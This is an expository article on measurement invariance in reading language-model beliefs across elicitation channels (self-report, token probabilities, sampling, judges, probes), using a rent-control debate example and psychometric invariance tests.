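# Measurement invariance when a language model's beliefs are compared across elicitation channels

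## What is a language model's belief, and how is it read?

Measurement invariance is a requirement from psychometrics, the theory of psychological measurement. It holds when the same underlying value would yield the same distribution of readings across all the occasions or instruments that a researcher compares. It matters for large language models because researchers read a model's beliefs in several different ways and sometimes subtract one kind of reading from another.

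Suppose a researcher gives a model the claim "Rent control reduces the supply of rental housing" and asks it to rate its agreement from 0 to 100. The model answers 80, then debates the claim with a second model for several rounds. Afterwards, the researcher has a third model score the belief expressed in the first model's closing statement, and the score is 55. The researcher reports that the first model lost confidence during the debate.

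The 80 is the model's own answer, but the 55 is another model's reading of a speech, and a speech that conceded a few exceptions might have scored 55 before the debate too. An instrument here is one fully specified reading procedure, including the question's wording, the response scale and the scoring rule as well as the general method. The apparent update is the later reading minus the earlier one, whichever instruments produced them. A comparison is mixed-instrument if the two readings come from different instruments, and the instrument artifact is the part of the apparent update due to the switch. We can't tell from the two numbers alone how much of the 25-point difference is artifact and how much is real change.

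### The operational sense of belief

"Belief" here means the degree to which a model treats a proposition as true. This definition is operational and assumes nothing about consciousness. It is close to the one in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026), which models belief as a latent variable, an unobserved number between 0 and 1 that many outputs reflect with some noise. Smolin and Wilder gave each model 16 prompts about each of 500 cases in three domains: screening for kidney disease, the deduction game Werewolf, and forecasts of social science experiments. Some prompts asked for probabilities and others for decisions. They tested whether a single number per case, inferred from one kind of answer, predicted the other kind. This number ranked the held-out answers correctly in roughly 80 to 95% of comparisons for highly capable models, but did much worse for weaker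 ones. Attributing beliefs to a model therefore helps predict the answers of some models, but helps rather little for others. All 16 outputs were text the model wrote, so the results don't show whether its token probabilities or internal activations reflect the same quantity.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria for an internal representation to count as belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across topics, and use, meaning that the model draws on the representation when it produces its output. Each is a matter of degree. To the older objection that a language model cannot believe anything because it only predicts the next word, they reply that we cannot infer how a system works from what its designers trained it to do. Tracking the truth may help a model predict text, much as it arose in humans as a by-product of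 selection for reproductive fitness. This shows only that belief is possible, and they are open to finding that no model has beliefs.

Papers differ in what they call a model's belief. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) uses "model belief" only for what is recovered from token log-probabilities. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, use "belief" for whatever shows in a model's responses or actions. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, also reads token probabilities but declines to call them beliefs. Two papers that report a "belief shift" may therefore be measuring different things.

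### Five elicitation channels

An elicitation channel is a general way of reading a model's belief. The table lists five channels for the rent-control claim, with invented readings.

| Channel | Reading for the claim | Range and unit | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | "agree", or 80, or 0.8 | A category; 0–100 points of agreement; or a probability from 0 to 1 | Any chat interface |
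| Token probability | 0.80 | 0 to 1, as a share of the probability on the allowed answers | Log-probabilities from the provider, or the model's weights |
| Repeated sampling | 16 of 20 answers | 0 to 1, in steps of one twentieth | Any chat interface, with many calls |
| Judge | 55 | Whatever the rubric fixes, here 0–100 points | A transcript or a record of actions |
| Linear probe | 1.4, or 0.80 after rescaling | An unbounded score, or 0 to 1 | Internal activations |

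To get a self-report, a researcher asks the model for a choice, a rating or a probability. In a forced choice, the model picks the supporting or the opposing statement, and a researcher with many such claims counts how many picks flip. A rating gives a degree of agreement. On the scale that Geng and colleagues use, 0 is complete agreement with the opposing statement, 50 is neutral and 100 is complete agreement with the supporting one. *System1-Arena* (2026) instead has closed models state a probability for every permitted option, with the probabilities summing to 1. An agreement rating of 80 doesn't necessarily mean the same thing as a stated probability of 0.8. A model could consider the rent-control claim 95% likely and still rate its agreement at 80 because the claim as worded omits the exceptions.

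The confidence a model reports can depend heavily on the format in which it is asked. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) measured how confident five small Qwen2.5 models were in their own answers. The models gave an integer from 0 to 100, chose one of five verbal labels, and chose whether to answer or pass when a wrong answer lost two points. The pairwise rank correlations between the three formats were 0.13, −0.07 and 0.25. Of 15,000 integer ratings, 13,121 were 90 or higher, yet in about a quarter of those cases the model passed when given the choice. These results should not be generalized to current frontier systems, because the models tested have at most seven billion parameters, and Smolin and Wilder found stated probabilities to be fairly good measurements in highly capable models.

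Refusal is a separate problem for self-report. A model whose developer trained it to stay neutral on contested policy may answer 50 to the rent-control question or decline to answer, and neither response is necessarily good evidence of how it would advise a city council. How a refusal is treated depends on the scoring rule. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) retried refused and malformed answers until it got a valid one, but another researcher might record them as missing.

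Token probability takes the reading one step before the answer appears. At each position the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary (a token is a word or a piece of one). Exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum over the vocabulary turns the scores into probabilities:

p(True) = exp(z(True)) / Σ exp(z)

Here z is a logit and the sum runs over all tokens. The researcher words the prompt so that the answer should be a single token, "True" or "False". If "True" gets probability 0.41 and "False" gets 0.10, the normalised reading is 0.41 / (0.41 + 0.10), or 0.80. This reading depends only on the gap between the two logits. The gap here is 1.4, and 1 / (1 + exp(−1.4)) is also 0.80.

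That calculation leaves out almost half of the probability. The missing share sat on other openings, perhaps "It" or "Economists", and the normalised figure doesn't show that it was excluded. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) gives some evidence that its two scored options held a reduced share of the total. Reporting the coverage, which is the summed probability of the valid answers, makes this loss visible. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) flags any cell whose coverage falls below 0.90 and leaves it out of analyses that need the full distribution.

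The order of the options also affects the reading. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) ask a question with K options K times, rotating the options so that each outcome occupies each position once, and combine the results to cancel the bias. For the rent-control claim, that takes two queries. Reasoning is harder to deal with. If the model writes out an argument before it answers, the probability of the answer token is conditional on that argument, as *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) points out, so it doesn't measure how uncertain the model was beforehand. A model that has just written three paragraphs on shrinking rental stock may well put nearly all the probability on "True". Qian switches reasoning off for these readings so that the answer letter comes first, but the model debated with reasoning on, so the readings describe it in a different mode from the one it debated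 in.

Repeated sampling needs no access to probabilities. The researcher asks the same question 20 times in fresh conversations and counts the answers. If 16 are "True", the share is 0.80, with a standard error of about 0.09. For one-word answers at a temperature of 1, the share approaches the normalised token probability as the sample grows. Temperature divides the logits before the model draws a token. At 0.5, the logit gap of 1.4 becomes 2.8 and the expected share rises from 0.80 to 0.94, although the model has not changed. Researchers cannot always choose the temperature. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, a compatibility guide for developers, says that Claude 4.7 and later models reject any temperature below 1. It also limits each request to one answer, so 20 samples take 20 requests.

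Longer answers have to be classified before they can be counted. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, a second model classified sampled replies about fictional entities as "real" or "not real". One method of installing a belief in Llama 3.3 70B trailed another by 33.8 percentage points on token probabilities and by 15.8 on the classified samples. The methods ranked in the same order on both channels, but the gap was less than half as large on the samples. Some sampling measures don't show whether the model accepts or rejects a claim. Ghosh and colleagues drew ten answers per question and computed their semantic entropy, which measures how much the answers differ in meaning. A model that answered "True" ten times would get the same score as one that answered "False" ten times.

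A judge is a person or a second model that scores the belief expressed in the first model's writing or actions. To score the closing statement in the opening case, the judge receives the claim, the statement and a rubric defining scores of 0, 50 and 100. For actions, Geng and colleagues gave models tasks in which the choice of a tool implied a stance, and had GPT-5-mini judge the position behind the choice. Picking a vegan restaurant, for example, might imply support for veganism. For rent control, the task might be to select one of two briefing papers for a housing committee, but the choice could reflect the model's estimate of what the committee wanted rather than its own belief.

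When belief is read from a model's text, style and concessions are the most obvious things that can distort the reading. One of Qian's debates concerned the statement that a university education is more important for a boy than for a girl. Two models, Inkling and GPT-5.6 Terra, completely disagreed with it. Terra, which was instructed to stress-test positions, attacked two of Inkling's reasons: that university suits everyone and that it is a fundamental right. Inkling accepted both corrections and rewrote its position, but still completely disagreed with the statement. A judge scoring the rewritten text for conviction could easily give it a lower score. The judge's score may also measure something other than belief in the original claim. Qian's judge rated how far each reply agreed with the other debater's message.

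The linear probe uses the model's internal activations instead of its output. A researcher runs matched statements, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Italy", through the model and records the activations for each at a chosen layer as a list of numbers, h. A simple classifier then learns a weight vector w and an offset b such that w·h + b tends to be positive for the true statements and negative for the false ones. The researcher reads the rent-control claim by running it through the model and computing the same sum. Real activations have thousands of dimensions, but in a two-dimensional example with h = (1.2, 0.5), w = (1.5, −0.8) and b = 0, the score is 1.8 − 0.4 = 1.4, which the logistic function converts to 0.80.

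That 0.80 is the classifier's confidence that the activations fall on the "true" side of a line fitted to its training statements, and different training statements would give a different line. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) raise a related objection that the labels bring in outside information, which complicates reading the output as the model's own belief. The probe may also have learned the topic of the statements rather than their truth. Ghosh and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model's sampled answers would disagree, and in 9 of 11 fact-retrieval settings a classifier that saw only the words of the question did at least as well as the probe at the earliest layer where the probe worked. Those probes were not trained to predict truth, but truth probes face the same risk. If most of the false training statements happened to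 be about economics, the rent-control claim might score low for that reason alone.

### Why studies mix instruments

Much of the mixing happens because providers limit access to log-probabilities. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, tabulates which closed models return them. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 returned them for the top 20 tokens at each position, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return them for only five, and only in some configurations. Google's Gemini returned them in version 2.5 Pro but stopped in 3.0 Pro. Anthropic's Claude has never returned them. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) reports that the provider of Astra, a frontier model, returned an error when log-probabilities were requested. The paper therefore treats any confidence from Astra as a self-report and does not substitute it for a trained probability.

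Other studies use both kinds of reading. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, take a model's probabilities either from what it writes or from its token log-probabilities. *System1-Arena* gives closed and open models different prompts because it obtains their probabilities in different ways. In Qian's mixed committees, the token readings cover only the two open-weight members, so the GPT member has only self-reports and judged text. Repeated sampling can replace token readings, but *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) notes that it is less efficient than reading everything in a single pass.

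In these cases the instruments differ mainly from model to model. A before-and-after comparison can use the same instrument both times, as Geng and colleagues did when they put the same query to the model before and after the intervening task. But switching instruments can be more convenient. Before a debate, a rating takes one short call and no preparation. Afterwards, the conversation may be closed, the provider may have retired that version of the model, or the researcher may be working from debates that someone else ran. Even when the researcher can ask again, repeating the question can itself change the model's answer. A transcript stays available for as long as anyone keeps the file. Without access to the model, the researcher can't request another rating or probe activations, so unless someone logged the probabilities at the time, the only channel left for the second reading is a judge.

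## How large an update can a change of instrument produce on its own?

In the rent-control case, the researcher has a self-report of 80 from before the debate and a judge's score of 55 from after it. The model could also have rated its agreement again after the debate, and the judge could have scored a statement that the model wrote beforehand. Suppose the second self-report would have been 74 and the judge's earlier score 62.

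| | Before the debate | After the debate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 80 (observed) | 74 | −6 |
| Judge | 62 | 55 (observed) | −7 |
| Judge minus self-report | −18 | −19 | −1 |

On either channel the model moved 6 or 7 points away from the claim. The researcher reports 25.

### Two splits of one difference

Write S for the self-report and J for the judge, with 0 for before and 1 for after. The apparent update is J₁ − S₀. Adding and subtracting S₁ gives

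J₁ − S₀ = (S₁ − S₀) + (J₁ − S₁) = −6 − 19 = −25

and adding and subtracting J₀ gives

J₁ − S₀ = (J₁ − J₀) + (J₀ − S₀) = −7 − 18 = −25.

Both lines hold for any four numbers, so they need no theory of belief, but they give different sizes for the artifact. If we measure the change by self-report, the artifact is the gap between the instruments after the debate, −19. If we measure it with the judge, the artifact is the gap before the debate, −18. The difference between the two splits is the channel-by-time interaction, (J₁ − J₀) − (S₁ − S₀), which here is −1. The arithmetic gives no reason to prefer either split.

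Survey statisticians often assume that the interaction is zero. In *Intervention analysis with state-space models to estimate discontinuities* (2010), van den Brakel and Roels model a survey's result in a given year as the true value plus a bias from the survey's design. If that bias stays constant, the gap is the same before and after, and the two splits agree. There is less reason to assume this for language models. In *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), Jhang had models state the probability of a claim with and without one sentence of new evidence. One format asked for a single probability, and the other asked for five weighted estimates, which Jhang averaged. The average movement in the expected direction was 25.3 points on the first format and 22.8 on the second for gpt-6.1-sol, but 20.0 and 6.3 for OLMo-2 7B. The OLMo-2 difference is an interaction of nearly 14 points, so the artifact has no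 single size.

With only the 80 and the 55, the researcher can compute neither split. If the model would still have rated its agreement at 80 after the debate and the judge would have given 55 before it, the debate changed nothing and the whole −25 is artifact. If those two missing readings were 55 and 80 instead, the whole −25 is change. If they were 90 and 45, the model moved 10 points *towards* the claim, and a gap of −35 between the instruments hid the movement. The self-report could have changed by anything from −80 to +20, because it started at 80 on a scale from 0 to 100. The researcher already knew that range before the debate began, and the judge's 55 doesn't narrow it without some assumption about the gap.

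A long series of earlier readings would help a little. Van den Brakel and Roels project the old trend forward and treat the jump at the switch as the effect of the new design, but they warn that this estimate would also include any real change that happened at the same moment. In a debate study, the debate always happens at that moment. Only a design that fills all four cells avoids this problem.

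### Gaps measured while the belief stood still

Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, ran into this problem when it moved its surveys from the telephone to the web. Between 2009 and 2014, just under two-thirds of its phone respondents said that gays and lesbians faced a lot of discrimination. In a 2014 experiment, Pew randomly assigned half the respondents to the phone and half to the web. On the phone 62% said so, compared with 48% on the web, so the change of instrument accounted for 14 points. Without the phone group, the web result would have looked like a steep fall in perceived discrimination. Pew's *From Telephone to the Web* covers all 60 questions in the experiment, which had 3,003 respondents. The gaps between phone and web ranged from 0 to 18 points with a mean of 5.5, and most of those under 5 points could be sampling error.

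Those figures concern people who heard or read much the same question. In language models, a change that looks smaller can have a much larger effect. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers that five open models had already given and computed the probability of each answer's tokens after different introductory text. The mean score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which asked for a best guess and a probability. The models and answers were the same, so the change in the preceding text alone raised the mean score by 58 points. The score is the geometric mean of the token probabilities of a free-text answer, which is more fragile than the share of "True" against "False", so I would not apply the 58-point figure to the rent-control reading. The context also changed how the answers ranked against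 each other, so subtracting a constant would not fix the comparison.

The scoring rule alone can produce a difference this large. In a side experiment on 150 prompts, Jhang compared gpt-4o-mini's single stated probability with its five weighted estimates, scored in three ways from the same replies. On average, the weighted mean was 8.7 points lower than the single probability, the plain mean was 17.6 points lower, and the estimate with the most weight was 3.2 points higher. A researcher who used the top-weighted estimate before an event and the plain mean after it could therefore report a fall of about 21 points even if the model's estimates had not changed. For gpt-4.1-mini, the same switch would produce a fall of about 7 points.

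### Unlike scales and ceilings

Some of these gaps follow from the scales alone. Suppose a model rates 100 claims at 80 each, and after a debate a yes/no judge marks every closing statement as supporting its claim. The average rises 20 points, from 80 to 100%, although the model would still rate each claim at 80. The yes/no scale can also miss a large change or inflate a tiny one. If the judge's cutoff corresponds to a rating of 50, a fall from 80 to 55 on every claim leaves the share of supporting statements at 100%, while a fall from 52 to 48 takes it to zero. *Interindividual Variability in Functional Food Clinical Trials* (2026) similarly objects to sorting patients into responders and non-responders because the cutoff creates an artificial distinction between people just above and just below it.

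A yes/no judge also makes mistakes, and the mistakes don't cancel. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the arithmetic for judges of correct answers, and it carries over to statements that support a claim. Let θ be the share that truly support it, q₁ the judge's sensitivity (how often it passes a supporting statement) and q₀ its specificity (how often it rejects one that doesn't). The share that the judge passes is

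p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the example of a judge that wrongly rejects 10% of the statements that support their claims and wrongly passes 30% of those that don't. If θ is the true share of supporting statements, the share the judge passes is p = 0.3 + 0.6θ. When θ is 20%, the judge passes 42%, so a researcher who switched to this judge after an accurate first reading would see a rise of 22 points even if the true share hadn't changed. If the same judge had made both readings, the 0.3 would cancel and the measured change would be 0.6 times the real one. That factor is Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. Fiedler's estimates of J for two judges on mathematics and biology questions range from 0.09 to 0.67. At 0.09, a real fall of 30 points would show up as a fall of less than 3.

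A ceiling on the self-report scale can also make an update appear to go in the wrong direction. A model that already rates a claim at 100 cannot go higher, whatever evidence it then reads. Suppose it reads and accepts a strong argument for the claim, and a judge would score its text at 85 before and 95 after. The self-report is 100 both times. If the self-report is used before and the judge's score after, the model appears to have become 5 points *less* favourable.

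Answers near the ends of the scale are common. When Jhang asked three models for a single probability, between 25% and 42% of the answers were at most 5 or at least 95. Answers given before the evidence make up half the weight in these figures. Asking for five estimates reduced the share to between 4% and 14%. Round numbers have a similar effect away from the ends. In the two small models, between 16% and 29% of the evidence sentences left the stated probability unchanged, and Jhang suggests that the model may just have given the same round figure twice.

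### Claims chosen for their first reading

Researchers who want to see a belief weaken have good reason to start with claims that the model holds firmly. That choice produces a fall by itself. Suppose the model's ratings over a large pool of claims average 60, with a reliability of 0.6. This means that 60% of the variance in the ratings reflects lasting differences between claims and the rest is noise, which a second asking would not repeat. The researcher keeps the claims that the model rated at 90. If nothing happens to the model and the researcher asks again in the same way, the expected reading is

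60 + 0.6 × (90 − 60) = 78.

The 12-point fall is regression to the mean. A claim gets to 90 partly because the model favours it and partly because the noise happened to push its rating up, and on the second asking the noise is as likely to push down. (The formula assumes a straight-line relation between the first and second readings. Ratings that pile up near 100 will strain that, so the 12 is approximate.)

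Changing the instrument can make the fall larger. If the second instrument has the same mean and spread as the first, the correlation between the two replaces the reliability in the calculation. At a correlation of 0.3, the expected second reading is 69, a fall of 21 points from 90. A correlation of 0.3 is not especially low, since the confidence formats that Ghosh and colleagues compared in small models agreed even less.

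The amount of noise that can produce regression to the mean depends on the model. When Jhang gave a model the same prompt twice, the two stated probabilities differed on average by 9.6 points for Qwen3-8B, 7.7 for OLMo-2 and 2.3 for gpt-6.1-sol. Asking several times before choosing the claims reduces the regression. If the noise is independent each time, asking four times raises a reliability of 0.6 to about 0.86, and claims that average 90 should then average about 86 when the model is asked again.

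A control group shows how much of a fall comes from the selection. *The need to control for regression to the mean* explains that people tend to seek medical treatment when their symptoms are at their worst, so many would improve anyway, and a placebo group improves for the same reason. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of whether talking with an AI weakens people's conspiracy beliefs, participants had to rate their chosen belief at or above the midpoint of the scale. Those who talked with the AI about something else came down by only 1.40 points, so regression explains little of the effect in that study. The equivalent control for a model would be to measure its belief in the same selected claims again after a conversation about an unrelated subject.

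The instrument itself can also cause selection. *How can the use of different modes of survey data collection introduce* (2025), an introduction to the problem in surveys, separates a mode's effect on how people answer from its effect on who answers. For a model, the counterpart of who answers is which claims get a reading. Suppose the model rates 80 of 100 claims at 80 each and refuses the other 20 as too contested, while the judge scores text on all 100 and gives the refused ones 50 each. Even if the judge's scores match the model's ratings on the other 80, the average drops from 80 to 74. The researcher can easily avoid this drop by comparing only the claims that have both readings.

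### What a larger sample removes

Adding claims reduces noise but not bias. Suppose the rent-control figures are averages over many claims and the difference for a single claim has a standard deviation of 14 points. With 100 claims the standard error of the average is 1.4, and with 10,000 it is 0.14. The estimate is near −25 in both cases, with a smaller margin of error in the larger study. Schultzberg (2026) makes the same point in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* about model judges that score two versions of a product differently, where adding tasks only makes the biased estimate more precise. If the gap varies from claim to claim, averaging reduces the variation but leaves the mean gap, and there is no reason to expect that mean to be zero.

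Regression to the mean comes from random error but acts like a bias, so averaging over more claims doesn't remove it. In the example above, adding more claims with a first reading of 90 brings the average fall closer to 12 points, not closer to zero, because the researcher chose claims whose errors leaned the same way. Taking more readings of each claim before choosing lets the errors cancel.

Adding similar judges does little to correct the errors they share. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested majority votes among similar model judges on two benchmarks. Predictions of the vote's accuracy that treated the judges' errors as independent were off by a median of 7.8 and 9.3 percentage points. Predictions that accounted for the correlation between errors were off by less than one point. If all the judges are biased against concessions, a majority vote won't correct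 for it. Better judges do help. On one of the benchmarks, swapping the order of the answers flipped 32% of a very small model's verdicts, compared with 12 to 15% for the strongest models. Those models are still biased by answer order, and adding more of them to the panel doesn't remove that bias.

### Hidden and reversed updates

A change of instrument can also cancel a real change, so a null result from a mixed-instrument comparison is no safer than a positive one. Cancellation happens when the gap between the instruments is about as large as the real change and has the opposite sign. Suppose the true share of supporting statements falls from 60% to 50%. An accurate first reading gives 60%. The judge that wrongly passes 30% of non-supporting statements and wrongly rejects 10% of supporting ones then gives 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.5, which is also 60%. Van den Brakel and Roels raise the same possibility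 for redesigned surveys, where the absence of a significant difference may hide a real development.

If the gap between channels opposes the real change and is larger than it, the measured change has the wrong sign. In the rent-control table, if the researcher had used the judge before the debate and the self-report after it, the readings would have been 62 and 74. The researcher would then have reported that the debate *strengthened* the model's belief by 12 points, even though the readings fell on both channels.

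Pew Research Center's *Trends are a cornerstone of public opinion research* gives a real example. In the summer of 2017, 65% of phone respondents said that the American economic system unfairly favours powerful interests. Pew ran a later survey both by phone and online, and 60% of phone respondents and 70% of online respondents said so. The phone trend shows a fall of 5 points, if it shows a change at all. Because the web added 10 points, comparing the 2017 phone result with the later online result would show a rise of 5 points instead.

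Even after correcting for the judge's errors, the estimated difference can still have the wrong sign. Fiedler compared the accuracy of two models on biology questions, where one judge's J was 0.18 for the first model's answers and 0.53 for the second's. A correction that used one model's error rates for both could turn a truly positive difference into a confidently negative estimate. Fiedler's comparison was between two models at one time, but one model's writing before and after a debate may differ enough to cause the same error.

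A researcher can be sure of the direction of an apparent update only if the gap between the two instruments is known to be smaller than the update. A fall of 25 points would still be a fall if the gap were 18 points, the largest in Pew's phone and web experiment, but it might not be if the gap were 58 points, which Kim and Kang produced by changing a prompt. Neither figure is an upper limit on the gap between a model's rating of a claim about rent control and a judge's score of the model's closing speech, so the researcher would have to measure that gap.

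## What must hold before readings from two instruments can be compared?

To measure the gap, the researcher could have the model rate a few dozen other claims and have the judge score what the model writes about them. Suppose the judge's scores average 18 points lower than the model's ratings. Adding 18 to the judge's 55 gives 73, which looks comparable with the first reading of 80. But the correction works only if the gap is the same for rent control and for a model that has just finished a debate. Psychometrics has a formal condition for when such a correction is valid.

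### Meredith's definition and the linear model

William Meredith set out the condition in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance* (1993), and Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, restate it for language models:

F(X | latent value, group) = F(X | latent value)

X is the reading and F is its distribution. The condition is that once we know the latent value, also knowing the group doesn't help us predict the reading. In psychology the groups are usually populations, such as speakers of two languages. In the rent-control case they are the two instruments, or the two occasions. The condition fails if the same degree of belief produces self-reports around 74 and judge's scores around 55.

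Checking whole distributions is hard, so most applied work assumes a straight line:

reading = intercept + loading × latent value + error

The intercept is the reading at a latent value of zero, the loading is the number of units the reading moves when the latent value moves by one, and the error averages out to zero. Suppose that the model's belief about rent control was 0.6 before the debate and 0.5 after it, and that the self-report has an intercept of 44 and a loading of 60, while the judge has an intercept of 20 and a loading of 70. The expected self-reports are then 44 + 60 × 0.6 = 80 and 44 + 60 × 0.5 = 74. The expected judge's scores are 20 + 70 × 0.6 = 62 and 20 + 70 × 0.5 = 55. These are the four readings of the earlier example, and the gap between the instruments now has a formula:

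judge − self-report = (20 − 44) + (70 − 60) × latent value

At 0.5 the gap is −24 + 5 = −19, and at 0.6 it is −24 + 6 = −18. The intercepts account for nearly all of the gap. The unequal loadings make it vary with the belief, which produced the interaction of −1.

A straight line can't hold everywhere on a bounded scale. The self-report line would pass 100, the top of its scale, at a latent value of about 0.93, so it must bend before then. For yes/no decisions, Smolin and Wilder use a logistic curve, in which the log-odds of a "yes" equal an intercept plus a slope times the log-odds of the belief. The intercept and slope have the same roles as in the linear model.

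### Four levels of invariance

Psychometricians split the condition into levels, each of which adds a requirement to the one before.

| Level | What must be equal | What a researcher may then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which readings reflect which latent variable | Nothing numerical, but both instruments have the same structure |
| Metric | Also the loadings | Amounts of change |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Levels, so one instrument's reading may be subtracted from the other's |
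| Strict | Also the error variances | Spreads, and shares above a cutoff |

A supplement to *Potential of large language model-powered nudges* (2025) gives the usual rule for survey work. Metric invariance lets researchers compare path coefficients, which describe how strongly one variable predicts another, and scalar invariance lets them compare latent means.

If both instruments in the rent-control case had a loading of 60, a fall of 0.1 in the belief would lower either reading by 6 points. With loadings of 60 and 70, it lowers one reading by 6 points and the other by 7, a difference that hardly matters. Loadings can differ by much more. In OLMo-2, the readings from Jhang's two response formats moved by 20.0 and 6.3 points after the same evidence. If the evidence changed the same belief by the same amount both times, one loading was about three times the other.

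A loading can also be close to zero. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), six of seven small models stated a confidence of at least 95% on more than 87% of the questions for which they gave a usable answer. Readings that are nearly constant can't reflect much change in belief, and correcting the intercept wouldn't help. The finding covers one simple way of asking small models for a number, so it doesn't rule out self-report in general.

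Subtracting a reading on one instrument from a reading on another requires equal intercepts as well as equal loadings. If self-report and the judge both had loadings of 60 but had intercepts of 44 and 20 respectively, each would show the right change, but the judge's later score minus the earlier self-report would be 24 points too low. Intercept differences like this are common in language models. *Empirical Characterization of Inference-Time Elicited Probability Transformations in Large Language Models* (2026) compared self-reported with token probabilities and found similar relationships on both, with moderate systematic offsets and more variance in the token readings. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, tested the cultural values of 20 models under different roles and topics, and also tested 11 of them in Russian and at a second temperature. The models kept much the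 same rank order even when their absolute scores shifted by more than 20% of the scale. A reader could use those results to say which of two models leans further towards one pole, but not to subtract a score under one role from a score under another.

Strict invariance matters when a study counts beliefs instead of averaging them. Suppose 100 claims have the same latent value and both instruments average 70 on them, but the errors have a standard deviation of 5 points for the self-report and 15 for the judge. If the errors are normally distributed and the study counts a claim as firmly held when it scores at least 80, it would count about 2 claims using the self-report and about 25 using the judge, even though the latent values and average readings are the same.

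### How researchers test for invariance

The standard test is multi-group confirmatory factor analysis. The researcher collects several readings of each latent variable in each group, specifies which readings reflect which variable, and fits the model to the means and covariances. The first fit lets loadings and intercepts differ between groups. Later fits force the loadings to be equal, then the intercepts, then the error variances. If a constraint makes the model fit the data much worse, the researcher rejects that level of invariance.

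*In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) gives a worked example. A language model simulated people answering a psychological scale, and the test compared simulated men with simulated women.

| Model | Chi-square (degrees of freedom) | CFI |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | 1,114.49 (520) | .954 |
| Equal loadings | 1,151.36 (539) | .953 |
| Equal intercepts | 1,423.97 (558) | .932 |
| Equal error variances | 1,455.27 (583) | .931 |

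Chi-square measures how far the data lie from the model's predictions, so a higher value is worse. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how much better the model fits than one in which the readings are unrelated, and 1 is the best value. Requiring equal loadings raises chi-square by 36.87 for 19 degrees of freedom, which is significant at the 1% level, but lowers the CFI by only .001. The two criteria disagree because chi-square also depends on sample size, and with enough respondents even differences too small to matter become significant. Cheung and Rensvold, in *Evaluating Goodness-of-Fit Indexes for Testing Measurement Invariance* (2002), therefore recommend looking at the drop in CFI, and researchers commonly treat a drop of more than .01 as evidence against invariance. Requiring equal intercepts lowers the CFI by .021. The paper reports limited evidence for scalar invariance, and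 on the .01 rule the simulated men's and women's averages are not comparable.

Measurement invariance has a longitudinal version for before-and-after studies, in which the same respondents or claims appear on both occasions. This version has to allow for errors that persist. If the wording of a claim inflates the language model's rating before the debate, it will probably do so again afterwards, and a stable error will look like a stable belief unless the statistical model accounts for it.

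One self-report and one judge's score per claim on each occasion are too few for this test. Two occasions give four readings, which have ten variances and covariances. A model with one latent belief per occasion, free loadings and persistent errors within each channel has eleven parameters, so it has no unique solution. Several wordings of each question, read on both channels, would supply the missing information, but the test could still fail to give an answer. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of language models as stand-ins for survey respondents, tried the CFI comparison and left it out of its scores because the factor models did not converge reliably on the shorter scales.

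When a level of invariance fails, the cause may be a few items. An item shows differential item functioning if respondents with the same latent value tend to answer it differently depending on their group. *Two-sided receptivity to conversational AI agents in online dating* (2026) tested the translated items of a human survey by letting the parameters of one item at a time differ between the English form and the joint model. Two items stood out, and refitting the model with those two free left the other parameters essentially unchanged. This is partial invariance, and users can still compare scores across the forms if they free the two items or leave them out. For a language model, the items that function differently might be contested policy claims on which the developer trained it to answer 50, while its essays on the same claims take a side.

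### Why the comparison needs anchor items

These tests look for items that behave differently from the rest, so a shift that affects all the items alike escapes them. The reason is in the linear model. Add any amount c to the latent value and subtract loading × c from the intercept, and the expected reading stays the same:

(intercept − loading × c) + loading × (latent value + c) = intercept + loading × latent value

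The four rent-control readings fit two explanations. In the one used so far, the belief fell from 0.6 to 0.5 while the intercepts stayed at 44 and 20. In the other, the belief stayed at 0.6 while the intercepts fell to 38 and 13, which gives the same later readings of 38 + 36 = 74 and 13 + 42 = 55. No amount of data on these two channels can separate the explanations, because they predict the same numbers.

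Having two channels still helps somewhat. A fall in belief should move each channel in proportion to its loading, here by 6 and 7 points, and most accidental shifts in the intercepts would not match that ratio. If the self-report had fallen by 6 points and the judge's score by 30, a single change of belief could not fully explain the result. But some events would lower both channels by similar amounts without a change in belief. For example, a debate could make the model more guarded in everything it writes afterwards, including both its ratings and its speeches.

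An anchor item helps distinguish a change in belief from a change in how the model uses the scale. It is a proposition whose latent value the researcher knows or assumes is the same at both readings. If the model's rating of an anchor unrelated to the debate also falls by 6 points afterward, a change in scale use is the more likely explanation. If the anchor's rating stays the same, the fall on rent control is more likely to reflect a change in belief.

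Anchors can also link two instruments. Suppose that before the debate the model rates two other claims at 62 and 92, and the judge gives its statements about them 41 and 76. A difference of 30 points on the self-report then corresponds to 35 on the judge's scale, and the conversion is

judge = 41 + (35 / 30) × (self-report − 62).

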